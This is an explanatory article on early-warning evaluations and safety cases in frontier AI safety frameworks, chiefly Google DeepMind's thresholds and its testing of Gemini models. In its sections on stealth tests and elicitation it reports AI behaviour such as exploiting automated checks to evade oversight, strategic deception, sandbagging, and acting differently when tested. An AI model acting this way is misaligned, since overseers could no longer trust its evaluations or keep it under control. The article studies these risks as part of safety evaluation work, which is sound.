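# Early-warning evaluations and safety cases in frontier AI safety frameworks

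## What early-warning evaluations and safety cases are for

A frontier safety framework is a policy that sets out how an AI developer will test its most capable models for severe risks and what protections those models will need. These risks include a model helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into critical computer networks, or automating AI research faster than anyone can supervise it. Twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

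An early-warning evaluation is a test meant to show when a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. A safety case is a reasoned explanation, backed by test results and other evidence, of why a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Developers use early-warning evaluations to decide when to act, and safety cases to show that they have done enough to make a system safe.

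### Why the thresholds concern ability

Regulators in older industries set limits on risk itself. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing safely should not exceed one in a billion per hour of flight. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) regard this kind of limit as ideal for AI too, because people care about the likelihood and severity of harm. But nobody can yet estimate that likelihood reliably for a general-purpose model. Developers can, with some effort, measure what a model is able to do, so they set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could contribute to severe harm unless protections are in place. Training compute is even easier to measure but a much poorer guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

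A model's abilities are an imperfect measure of its risk, because the harm it does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access, and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability *could* lead to large-scale harm and neglected how likely that was, which can make a threshold stricter than it needs to be.

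Waiting for harm and then responding is worse for this class of risk. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench ineffective measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. With an engineered pandemic, the first conclusive evidence would be the pandemic itself. Some protections also lose their value if they come late. Better security cannot recover a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once a thief has copied them. For this reason, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), in its example of a model that could help with bioweapons, put strong security before building the model, not just before releasing it.

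### The chain of decisions

A developer begins with a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what stands in their way and what an AI model could supply. For example, someone with an undergraduate science degree might want to make a known pathogen but lack the practical know-how. The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which in this example is the ability to give such a person significant help. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used similar thresholds.

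No single test measures an ability described in those terms, so the developer chooses evaluations whose results should rise as a model nears the capability threshold. It then sets an alert threshold below that level. A result that reaches the alert threshold triggers a closer look and a response plan. In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the alert is meant to flag that a model may reach the dangerous level before the company's next full assessment. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) describes a similar arrangement as a yellow line ahead of a red one.

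After an alert, the developer assesses the model more deeply. Experts study it for longer, red-teamers (people who play the attacker) probe it, and the developer may run trials with human participants and revisit the threat model. If this work reveals a false alarm, Google DeepMind allows itself to update the alert threshold, provided the model is still far from the dangerous level and the risk remains acceptable.

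Otherwise the developer applies mitigations. Deployment mitigations limit what users can get out of the model, by training it to refuse, running classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, monitoring accounts and restricting access. Security mitigations protect the weights against theft and tampering. The risk that remains is called residual risk, and a safety case is the developer's argument that it is acceptable. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, put the burden of proof on the developer, since a reviewer should presume the system unsafe until the developer convincingly argues otherwise. They also say the safety case must do more than show that the company followed its own framework. Because a framework covers all of a company's frontier models, the safety case must explain why following it makes the particular system safe enough.

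Someone must then approve the release. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a 2025 report by an industry body of AI developers, describes companies that separate testers from decision-makers so that the testers feel less pressure from the product schedule. The decision-maker formally accepts the residual risk and has the authority to stop a launch. After release, users find new ways around the safeguards and new tools make an unchanged model more capable, so developers monitor use and apply what they learn to the next round of tests.

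In practice, the process is less orderly. Several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had triggered an alert, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that these developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution. When the deeper assessment is slow, acting on an unresolved doubt in this way is easier than resolving it.

### Three kinds of capability test

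How slow depends on the test. The Frontier Model Forum sorts current practice into three kinds.

A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one, mostly using benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with automatic scoring. If the new model does consistently worse on biology questions than a model the company has already judged safe, the company can stop investigating there. The assessment takes days and works well for models behind the frontier. It works poorly near a threshold, where a meaningful gain in ability may raise the score only slightly. Benchmarks also become less informative as the best models approach full marks, and their scores are only loosely related to real harm. In cybersecurity, for instance, benchmarks often consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, which reproduce only part of a real attack.

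In a bottleneck assessment, domain experts identify a step at which would-be attackers tend to fail, such as troubleshooting a virology experiment, and the developer tests whether the model can get a person past it. The yardstick is often the performance of human specialists. For a model near a threshold, the assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if something worrying turns up. If the model does poorly, that is reassuring only if the experts chose the right obstacle. It also doesn't rule out that an attacker could combine two models that make up for each other's weaknesses.

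In a threat simulation, people or models work through a large part of the harmful scenario with safe substitutes for the dangerous materials. When the concern is human misuse, the simulation usually compares people who have the model with people who have only ordinary resources. The difference in their success at the harmful task is called uplift. The Forum considers this the most direct widely available measure of risk. But it calls such studies extremely resource intensive and suggests running them periodically, to gauge the general state of the technology, instead of before every release.

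Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, to work alone on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All participants had the internet, and about half also had the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it got further along most of the intermediate steps. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource. For the cloning task, the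 models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents.

By then leading models were already outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, so a developer who relied on benchmarks alone would have overestimated the practical danger. But the trial does not prove that the danger is small. So few people finished that Hong and colleagues had to pool the tasks to get a usable estimate. They estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. The laboratory work also ended in August 2025, and developers had newer models to worry about by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

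Some uplift studies are cheaper to run. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured uplift among 57 novices who worked on benchmark questions and coding tasks at a computer. A study like that can show whether novices get expert answers from a model, but not whether they could follow them in a lab.

### Getting a model to show what it can do

All of these tests can underestimate a model's capabilities, because testers see only what they manage to draw out of it. Elicitation is the effort to draw out the model's best performance through prompting, tools, extra training and computing time. METR (2024) recommended at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, plus the best available scaffolding, which is the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a long task.

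On some agentic tasks, METR found that better elicitation changed results far more than moving to a newer version of the model did. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites this finding to criticize academic studies that test models without such elicitation. Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for an inability. Some developers therefore keep versions of a model with weaker safety training solely for testing, reasoning that a determined attacker would get past the refusals anyway.

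How much effort evaluators should put into eliciting a model's capabilities is a matter of judgement. The Frontier Model Forum suggests matching the effort to what a realistic adversary could manage, while allowing for techniques that outsiders discover after release. As of December 2025, METR found that seven of the twelve published policies committed to full elicitation. A newer problem is that models more often distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently when they do, according to Bengio and colleagues.

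### How far below the danger line the alert belongs

The gap between the alert threshold and the capability threshold is the safety buffer. It has to cover the progress that models may make before the next test and the ability that the last test missed. If both thresholds sit on one scale, the arithmetic is short:

alert threshold = capability threshold − (gain per month × months between tests) − allowance for missed ability

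As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the capability threshold corresponds to 80 points on some test, scores rise 4 points a month, the developer tests every six months, and weak elicitation may hide up to 10 points. The alert should then be set at 46, which is 80 minus 24 for six months of progress and 10 for weak elicitation. A model that scores 45 would raise no alert. Its true ability may be as high as 55, and six months of progress would bring it to 79 by the next test, just below the threshold.

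However, catching a model just short of the threshold leaves the developer almost no time to respond. If building the safeguards takes two months, the developer needs another 8 points of buffer, and the alert drops to 38. If scores were rising 8 points a month, the original alert would have to be set at 22. At the slower pace, testing every three months would allow the original alert to be set at 58. Google DeepMind provides for more frequent tests and different alert thresholds in case progress is too fast for its buffer.

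An alert set very low would go off for almost every new model, and staff would learn to discount it. In 2023, METR doubted that anyone could yet build tests that reliably caught early signs without constant false alarms. The inputs used to set an alert are also uncertain. Ability tends to jump with new models or methods, and a 4-point difference near the top of a scale may mean something quite different from the same difference near the bottom. Buhl and colleagues sketch an approach that doesn't use points. It allows for a year of expected gains from better prompting and scaffolding, plus some further training, and requires a new safety case once developments exceed that allowance.

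### Where the practice came from

Safety cases are much older than early-warning evaluations. The British nuclear industry formally introduced them in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Safety assurance in sectors such as energy, petrochemicals and transport had meant following design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could obey every rule without asking whether its plant was safe. Safety cases addressed this by requiring the company to argue that its plant was safe, and their use spread to aerospace, defence and, later, self-driving cars. Some critics say that safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are so hard to write or review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do.

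The frameworks date from 2023, when METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed "responsible scaling policies". A developer would state which AI abilities its current protections could handle, test for early signs of abilities beyond those, and pause if its protections became inadequate. METR offered this as a first step and said explicitly that it was not a substitute for regulation. It also suggested an exception for a developer that judged the risk from less careful rivals unacceptably high. That developer could continue if it had exhausted other remedies and said openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.

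Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework the same year. Google DeepMind followed on 17 May 2024. Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments that they would publish frameworks. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024) commits them to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to monitor how close a model comes to breaching them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The promise was voluntary, and METR's list of published frameworks at the end of 2025 includes only ten of the sixteen companies. One of the other six, the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.AI), has since worked with the Beijing group Concordia AI on a framework for models whose weights anyone can download, published in November 2026 as *Frontier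 Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

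## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds and the Gemini models

Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) and sets an alert threshold slightly below each. In 2025 its Gemini models reached two alert thresholds, one for cyber attacks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Google eventually judged that the models had not reached either CCL, though at first it could not rule out that one model had.

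### From a new version to a release

Under version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, testing starts with a quick check that Google DeepMind calls a material capability change assessment. After a round of post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves), staff compare the new model with the last version that was fully assessed. They consider its size, its origins, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks, and they may run a lighter version of the tests for dangerous capabilities.

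Google conducts the full version, called the critical capability assessment, before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It has to repeat the assessment for a later version only if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Staff therefore have to estimate what the full tests would reveal before deciding whether to run them. Google can also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, provided its reviewers would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a CCL.

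Google's main evidence comes from early-warning evaluations. It tries to give the model the scaffolding and computing time that outsiders would probably give it. An alert threshold can depend on test scores, but Google may also use expert judgement. It may look at its own laboratories to find out whether AI is speeding up AI research. Google reasons that nobody is likely to put much more effort into machine-learning research than it does, whereas outsiders may work harder than its testers to get dangerous help from a model.

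If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google estimates how far it still is from the CCL and draws up a response plan. Most plans will consist largely of mitigations, but after a false alarm Google may reset the alert threshold instead.

When a model reaches a CCL, Google builds safeguards, probes them with automated tests and red-teaming, improves them and assesses the residual risk. For misuse, that assessment can take into account how well the safeguards hold, how many people will have access to the model, how often anyone has attempted such misuse, and what rival models already offer. Google also prepares a safety case, and an internal body that it identifies only as the "appropriate governance function" decides whether the residual risk is acceptable. If monitoring after release reveals incidents, Google may revise the safety case and resubmit it.

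### What each level requires

Version 3.1 introduced a tier below the CCL, the Tracked Capability Level (TCL). For CBRN, both levels describe a model that gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", which are attacks that Google has modelled. They differ in the harm that results, which is "additional expected harm at severe scale" at the CCL and a material risk of attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm" at the TCL. Google gives no number of deaths or amount of damage that separates severe from significant, so an outsider cannot tell from the definitions alone which level a test result supports.

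The level determines what Google must do before a release.

| Level | Releases that need approval | Safety case | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN TCL | External | No | No set level |
| CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation CCLs | External | Yes | Level 2+ |
| Stealth and situational awareness TCL | External and high-risk internal | No | No set level |
| Research acceleration CCL | External and high-risk internal | Yes | Level 3 |
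| Research automation CCL | External and high-risk internal | Yes | Level 4 |

The last three cover internal use because a model that automates AI research or evades oversight could do harm inside Google before any customer has access to it. High-risk internal uses include automating research and building the company's security infrastructure. Google considers its background checks and access restrictions sufficient protection against employees misusing a model to plan an attack.

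The security levels follow a scale from RAND, a US research organization, that ranks defences by the strength of the attacker they should withstand. Google added level 2+, which gives extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. It recommends nothing higher than 2+ for cyber because defenders can automate their work too, and it thinks the harm to innovation from stricter security would outweigh the benefit. It recommends level 4 for full research automation because a thief with enough computing power could use such a model to build far more powerful ones. Google can accept a lower level if it judges its existing security adequate.

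The stealth TCL describes an ability that Google DeepMind previously treated as critical. Version 2.0 of the framework, from February 2025, had CCLs for models that might deceive their overseers, and Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring for models that reached the first of them. By late 2025, this first level described a model with enough stealth and situational awareness that Google could not rule out it significantly undermining human control. Version 3.1 uses almost the same words for the TCL, which is in the lower tier and needs no safety case. But the TCL has explicit criteria for accepting the risk, which the old, exploratory level lacked. Google must also periodically assess the risk from models that reach the TCL, including when staff use them internally.

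### From fixed intervals to triggers

In version 1.0 of its framework, published in May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In version 2.0, it intended only to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might represent an exceptional jump in capability. In version 3.1, a model's first external release or a material change triggers an evaluation.

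The newer approach focuses effort on models that have changed. With a fixed interval, however, outsiders could estimate how much progress the safety buffer had to cover. The gap between evaluations now depends on Google's release schedule and on what its staff consider a material change. The only firm deadline for a full assessment is the first external release, and by then Google's own researchers may have been using the model for some time.

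Version 3.0 of the framework, which Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that September in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, added a CCL for harmful manipulation and extended safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models at the advanced research levels. It also narrowed the CCL definitions to the threats that most needed strict control. In its tests, Google now tries to estimate the additional harm a model would cause in the world, whereas it previously focused on ability in isolation. This change affected the CBRN alert.

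### The cyber alert: Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company decided what a dangerous cyber ability would look like. Google studied at least ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. One or two specialists went through each attack with Google and estimated what each phase had cost, and Google estimated how much of each phase AI could foreseeably automate.

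From this work Google chose four skills to test: gathering information about a target, building attack tools, using them, and staying hidden. It wrote 50 challenges with an outside partner and rated 12 of them hard. It also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on three sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, from undergraduate to professional level, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a review of developers' testing by a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for helping attackers, but Google concluded that it had not reached the CCL.

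In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 challenges. It could run commands and scripts and search the web. In this kind of test, Google allows between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge and counts it as solved if any attempt succeeds. This scoring suits an early warning because an attacker can also try repeatedly. The model found an unintended shortcut in two of the 11. Google's experts read the transcripts, judged that it could probably have solved both the intended way, and counted them as solved.

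That put Gemini 3 Pro over the alert threshold. Google had expected these challenges to become too easy for models and had prepared a harder set of 13. Each simulates an entire attack, in which the model might have to break into one system, map the network and then break into another. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them from start to finish. Based on this preliminary result, Google judged that the model was still below the CCL, and it kept its cyber mitigations in place.

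The score of 0 of 13 is only limited reassurance, because a model that did most of an attack and left a person to finish it would also score zero, yet might save that person a great deal of effort. The CCL concerns help to attackers, and Google itself reasons that automating only part of the work can make attacks cheaper. Even combined with the score of 11 of 12, the result leaves a wide range of uncertainty about the model's ability. Outside testers narrowed that range a little by finding that Gemini 3 Pro was quicker than people at well-defined tool use and basic reverse engineering (working out how a program functions by taking it apart), but weaker on hard tasks.

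Google has since stopped using the older capture-the-flag puzzles because they added little to the newer benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, also reached the cyber alert threshold but not the CCL, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a third-party summary of Google's document. Because successive models keep reaching the threshold, the alert no longer gives early warning and has in practice become a standing reason to keep safeguards on.

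### The CBRN alert: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think

Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is a version of Gemini 2.5 that spends longer reasoning about a problem. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) came out on 1 August 2025. The model reached the cyber alert threshold and was the first Gemini model to reach the one for CBRN weapons. Google initially could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN CCL. The company's policy in such cases is to record the doubt and apply mitigations accordingly. By November, Google had concluded from further analysis that the model was below the CCL.

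CBRN ability is hard to reduce to a score. Google tests for it with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions and red-teaming, and its experts then make an overall judgement. It treats the multiple-choice results as only a weak signal.

Gemini 3 Pro did notably better than Deep Think at planning DNA cloning experiments, and its scores on troubleshooting virology experiments were not significantly different. Yet it did not reach the CBRN alert threshold. Google explains that the threshold now follows the September 2025 framework, which the company considers better calibrated to real-world harm.

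The rest of the evidence gives that verdict some support. Gemini 3 Pro's open-ended answers were mostly accurate but added little to what was already on the web and lacked the detail an attacker with modest resources would need. Red-teamers worked through attack scenarios stage by stage, compared the model's help with what the internet alone could provide, and found that the model mostly saved time. Its answers on nuclear topics were generally accurate and actionable but offered little new information. External testers found that its chemical and biological advice might save trained people time but gave less trained people little help and sometimes set them back. Another external evaluation rated the potential for radiological and nuclear misuse as moderate, the second of four levels on a scale that ends at catastrophic.

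Google also considered early results from a randomized laboratory trial in which Panoplia Laboratories gave novices access to language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google wanted to know whether good answers from a model lead to success in the laboratory. The trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that they often don't, which is a good reason to judge models by expected harm. But Google changed the measure between the two models, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the difference in their alerts comes from better measurement and how much from a higher threshold. Google kept its CBRN mitigations for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution.

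### Manipulation, AI research and stealth

Gemini 3 Pro did not come close to the alert threshold for manipulation. Google recruited 610 people online and measured their views on a topic before and after the experiment. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and allowed to use manipulative tactics. The others read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Google also recorded whether people would sign a petition or donate to a related cause. On most measures, the chatbot changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective.

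For AI research, Google used five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems that would each take a person several hours. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task. It scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the rest, and its combined score was well below the alert threshold for automating research. Google concluded that the model could not substantially speed up AI progress either, since RE-Bench covers only a narrow part of what researchers do. That argument works only while scores are low, because success on a narrow set of tasks would not show that a model could do the rest of a researcher's job.

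The stealth tests measured whether a model could evade oversight. In one, an agent handles customer support tickets and can work faster by breaking the rules, but automated checks on some of its work penalize violations. To get the best score, the agent has to work out how the checks operate and exploit them. A similar early version of Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of 11 situational awareness challenges, which test whether it can understand and use the details of its own setup. External testers found a substantial tendency towards strategic deception in limited circumstances. Google's experts thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at hiding what it did. They will need to revisit this conclusion as models improve at these tests, even if the tendency to deceive stays the same.

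### Gemini 4 Argon

Google first offered Gemini 4 Argon to cybersecurity defenders, as Riley (2026) reported on 30 September in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. On 13 October, the company published an account of its safety work, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far broader than the Gemini 3 Pro report. Google assessed Argon against TCLs as well as CCLs for CBRN weapons and loss of control. It also examined whether the model might recognize CBRN tests and deliberately underperform, which could make any low score misleading. Google evaluated how well the safeguards against cyber and CBRN misuse cover harmful requests and withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's restrictions.

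Google also assessed research acceleration more directly and found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. Some components were becoming automated, but people remained involved. This evidence fits the CCL better than a benchmark does, because the threshold is that a model *has been used* to speed up AI progress substantially. That definition also means Google can confirm the CCL only after the acceleration has begun, so any early warning has to come from the alert threshold below it.

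### Safety cases, acceptance criteria and disclosure

Google DeepMind researchers have published one safety case about a Gemini model. It is a 2025 inability argument, which claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The framework calls for a different kind of case, one showing that safeguards have made a model acceptably safe after it has reached a CCL. Google published no such case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Deep Think or Gemini 3 Pro, and the framework did not require one, because Google had judged all three to be below every CCL. The Argon report's tests of misuse safeguards are the kind of evidence such a case would need, but Google does not present them as a safety case.

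Version 3.1 does not commit Google to publishing the safety case, even if a model reaches a CCL. Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities if the model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. It may also tell other outside organizations. In both cases, confidentiality and security can limit what Google discloses.

That makes the acceptance criteria more important, but they are vague. Google DeepMind requires residual risk to be "acceptable" but sets no figure for it and no minimum performance for safeguards. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent commentary on the update, welcomes the TCLs and the stronger security standard. It criticizes the framework's reliance on internal judgement with little outside accountability, and calls the new governance section thin. That section is a single paragraph that names no committee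 or officer.

Google defends its approach by saying that the science of AI risk assessment is immature, so some of the analysis will be subjective. It also says that it cannot always know in advance which mitigations will suit models beyond the current frontier. It wants mitigations to be proportionate to the risk and to balance safety with innovation. These are fair reasons not to set a numerical limit on risk, but they do not explain why Google cannot say who makes the decision or publish the reasoning afterwards.

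Google has also been criticized for launching Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report. According to Fortune (2025), critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which was out by early May, explained that the company planned one detailed technical report per model family and would publish the next once the 2.5 series was generally available. This saves Google from writing a full report on every preview, but it also meant that people could be exposed to any danger the preview posed before the detailed report came out.

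Google was quicker with Gemini 3 Pro, publishing the separate framework report in the month of the launch. The record for its latest models is less clear. On 28 October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) introduced what Google called its strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Earlier Gemini models had repeatedly reached the alert threshold for cyber, yet Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to 5 November, lists no card for Carbon.

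## Two worked safety cases: lack of capability, and safeguards against misuse

Developers have published few complete safety cases, so the clearest examples are two that researchers wrote for hypothetical systems. One covers a model too weak to give attackers much help, and the other a model that could help them if its safeguards failed.

Both safety cases draw on *Safety Cases* (2024), which set out sixteen arguments a developer might use. It rated each on whether anyone could make it soon, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. No argument got the top rating on all three. In August 2024, when the UK government's AI Security Institute published *Safety cases at AISI*, its staff thought that existing models lacked the abilities behind certain severe risks, so capability test results were enough to support a safety case for those risks.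 Researchers have also sketched safety cases that rest on monitoring and containing a model that might work against its developer.

### The cyber inability template

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a model is not capable enough to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. It uses a notation called Claims Arguments Evidence. A claim is a statement about the world, and evidence is anything that supports it, such as a test result or an expert's opinion. An argument connects a claim to the evidence or other claims that support it. Some arguments split a broad claim into parts, which works only if the parts cover the whole claim. Others replace an untestable claim with a testable one, which works only if the replacement is fair. The template states these conditions as claims too, so that reviewers can challenge them.

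The top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. A full safety case would also include similar claims about other dangers, and would have to show that the risks are acceptable together as well as individually. Goemans and colleagues put no number on "unacceptable", because a figure would suggest more rigour than exists. Buhl and colleagues, in an illustrative sketch, required the yearly chance of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people to be below one in ten million. That threshold gives a reviewer a definite standard, but capability tests cannot demonstrate a probability that small.

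Below the top claim, the template separates conventional attacks from novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer relies on watching for them after release, revising the safety case if one appears, and having an emergency procedure for taking the system offline.

For conventional attacks, the developer writes risk scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, someone with technical skills but no security expertise looks for vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The model counts as giving uplift if it raises this person's performance to that of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. The developer needs to test at least the easiest harmful scenarios. Goemans and colleagues reason that if a model cannot help with those, it is unlikely to be dangerous in the others.

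That inference is weaker than it looks, because a skilled attacker may be able to use advice that a beginner cannot. External testers of Gemini 3 Pro found this pattern in chemistry and biology. Goemans and colleagues also acknowledge that the template needs to cover more than gains in skill, since AI could let the same attackers strike more often or on a larger scale.

The next step replaces the real attack with proxy tasks that evaluators can safely run and score. The template has two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. A finding task might require the model to identify the file that contains a flaw, and then the lines of code. The scores are meaningful only if the puzzles resemble the steps of a real attack or otherwise predict success at them, and if the pass mark separates one tier of attacker from the next. The best way to set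 the pass mark is to have real non-experts and apprentices try the puzzles with only an internet search for help, although volunteers may be less determined than criminals. Google would need evidence that its tests meet both conditions before it could base a safety case on Gemini 3 Pro's failure at all 13 simulated attacks.

The last group of claims concerns elicitation. Evaluators may have failed to bring out the model's full ability, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which is known as sandbagging. To rule out the first problem, evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until the gains become small, and independent reviewers read the transcripts. Fine-tuning on examples of good performance also gives some protection against sandbagging, because that training would be hard for a model to resist. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought frontier models were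 very unlikely to be capable of sandbagging. Developers can no longer assume this, and Google checked Gemini 4 Argon for sandbagging.

The template also records "defeaters", objections that would break a step if they turned out to be true.

| Step | Possible defeater | Suggested answer |
|---|---|---|
| Novel attacks | Harm arrives before monitoring catches it | Left to the full safety case |
| Novel attacks | The developer has strong incentives not to withdraw its model | Left to the full safety case |
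| Risk scenarios | Governments keep some attack methods secret | Work with national cybersecurity authorities |
| Proxy tasks | Evaluators choose tasks the model does badly on | Have outsiders validate the choice, or follow a task standard |
| Elicitation | Others have better techniques or training data than the evaluators | Set a conservative pass mark |
| Sandbagging | A sudden jump in ability lets a model evade fine-tuning | Track how ability grows across a family of models |

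The incentive to keep a model on the market is the hardest of these to address with a test. The UK AI Security Institute helped write the template, which it calls a proof of concept. It says a full safety case would also cover the company's safety culture and staff training.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, expect the people who write a safety case to be biased towards its conclusion, much as a defence lawyer is. They would therefore appoint challengers to look for defeaters, first within the team, then elsewhere in the company and finally outside it. They cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

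### How doubts add up

Goemans and colleagues treat every claim as either true or false, and suggest that later work attach probabilities. Suppose a conclusion needs all four of these premises: the scenarios cover the important attacks, the puzzles are fair substitutes, the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, and the scores are correct. A reviewer is 90% sure of each. If the premises are independent, the reviewer's confidence that all four hold is

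0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66%

So there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one premise is false, even though each looks well supported. The model might still be safe in that case, but the developer would no longer have shown that it is.

Real premises are rarely independent. For instance, the same rushed team may have picked the puzzles and run the tests. If a single mistake would make all four premises false, confidence in the conclusion could be as high as 90%. If the four 10% doubts never overlap, they add up to 40%, which leaves 60%. A reviewer who does not know how the premises are related can count on only 60%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion with independent premises, the reviewer would have to be about 98.7% sure of each.

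Barrett and colleagues tried this on one small part of the cyber template, the plan for novel attacks. They supposed that the developer would detect a new kind of attack within one day, update the safety case within five more days, and take the system offline within one more. For illustration, they gave the three steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and allowed for some doubt about the assumptions behind them. Multiplying all the probabilities gave about 20%. Subtracting the total doubt from 100% gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero. To reach 95% for this fragment alone, each of its seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%. They expect that to be extremely difficult, since several components are predictions about how people will behave in an emergency.

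Multiplying the probabilities of the premises makes a more thorough safety case look worse, because each hidden assumption the developer makes explicit adds another number below one. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding weak premises than for giving an overall score. A second line of defence helps because if two independent arguments each had an 80% chance of being sound, and either would be enough, confidence would rise to 96%. For the same reason, it makes sense that Google kept its safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro even though it judged the model to be below every CCL.

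### The safeguards case

Once tests show that a model without safeguards would give attackers real help, its developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the capability to do so. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer in this position, which argues that its AI assistant, with safeguards, adds less than a set amount of expected harm. The developer makes three supporting claims: the assistant could exceed that limit only by helping novices along one particular route to harm; the safeguards and the developer's response plans keep the risk from that route below the limit; and the safeguards will stay in place. A novice is defined as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on an attempt.

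The developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers on its inputs and outputs. It also checks customers' identities, bans suspicious accounts, pays for reports of jailbreaks and patches vulnerabilities every 24 hours.

To measure how well this works, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the route to harm. Red-teamers then try to get them answered, in any order and with any wording, while the developer records how many answers each person gets and how long it takes. Graders score each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's). To keep account bans from interrupting the work, the red-teamers carry on after a ban and the developer adds a time penalty. A separate team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.

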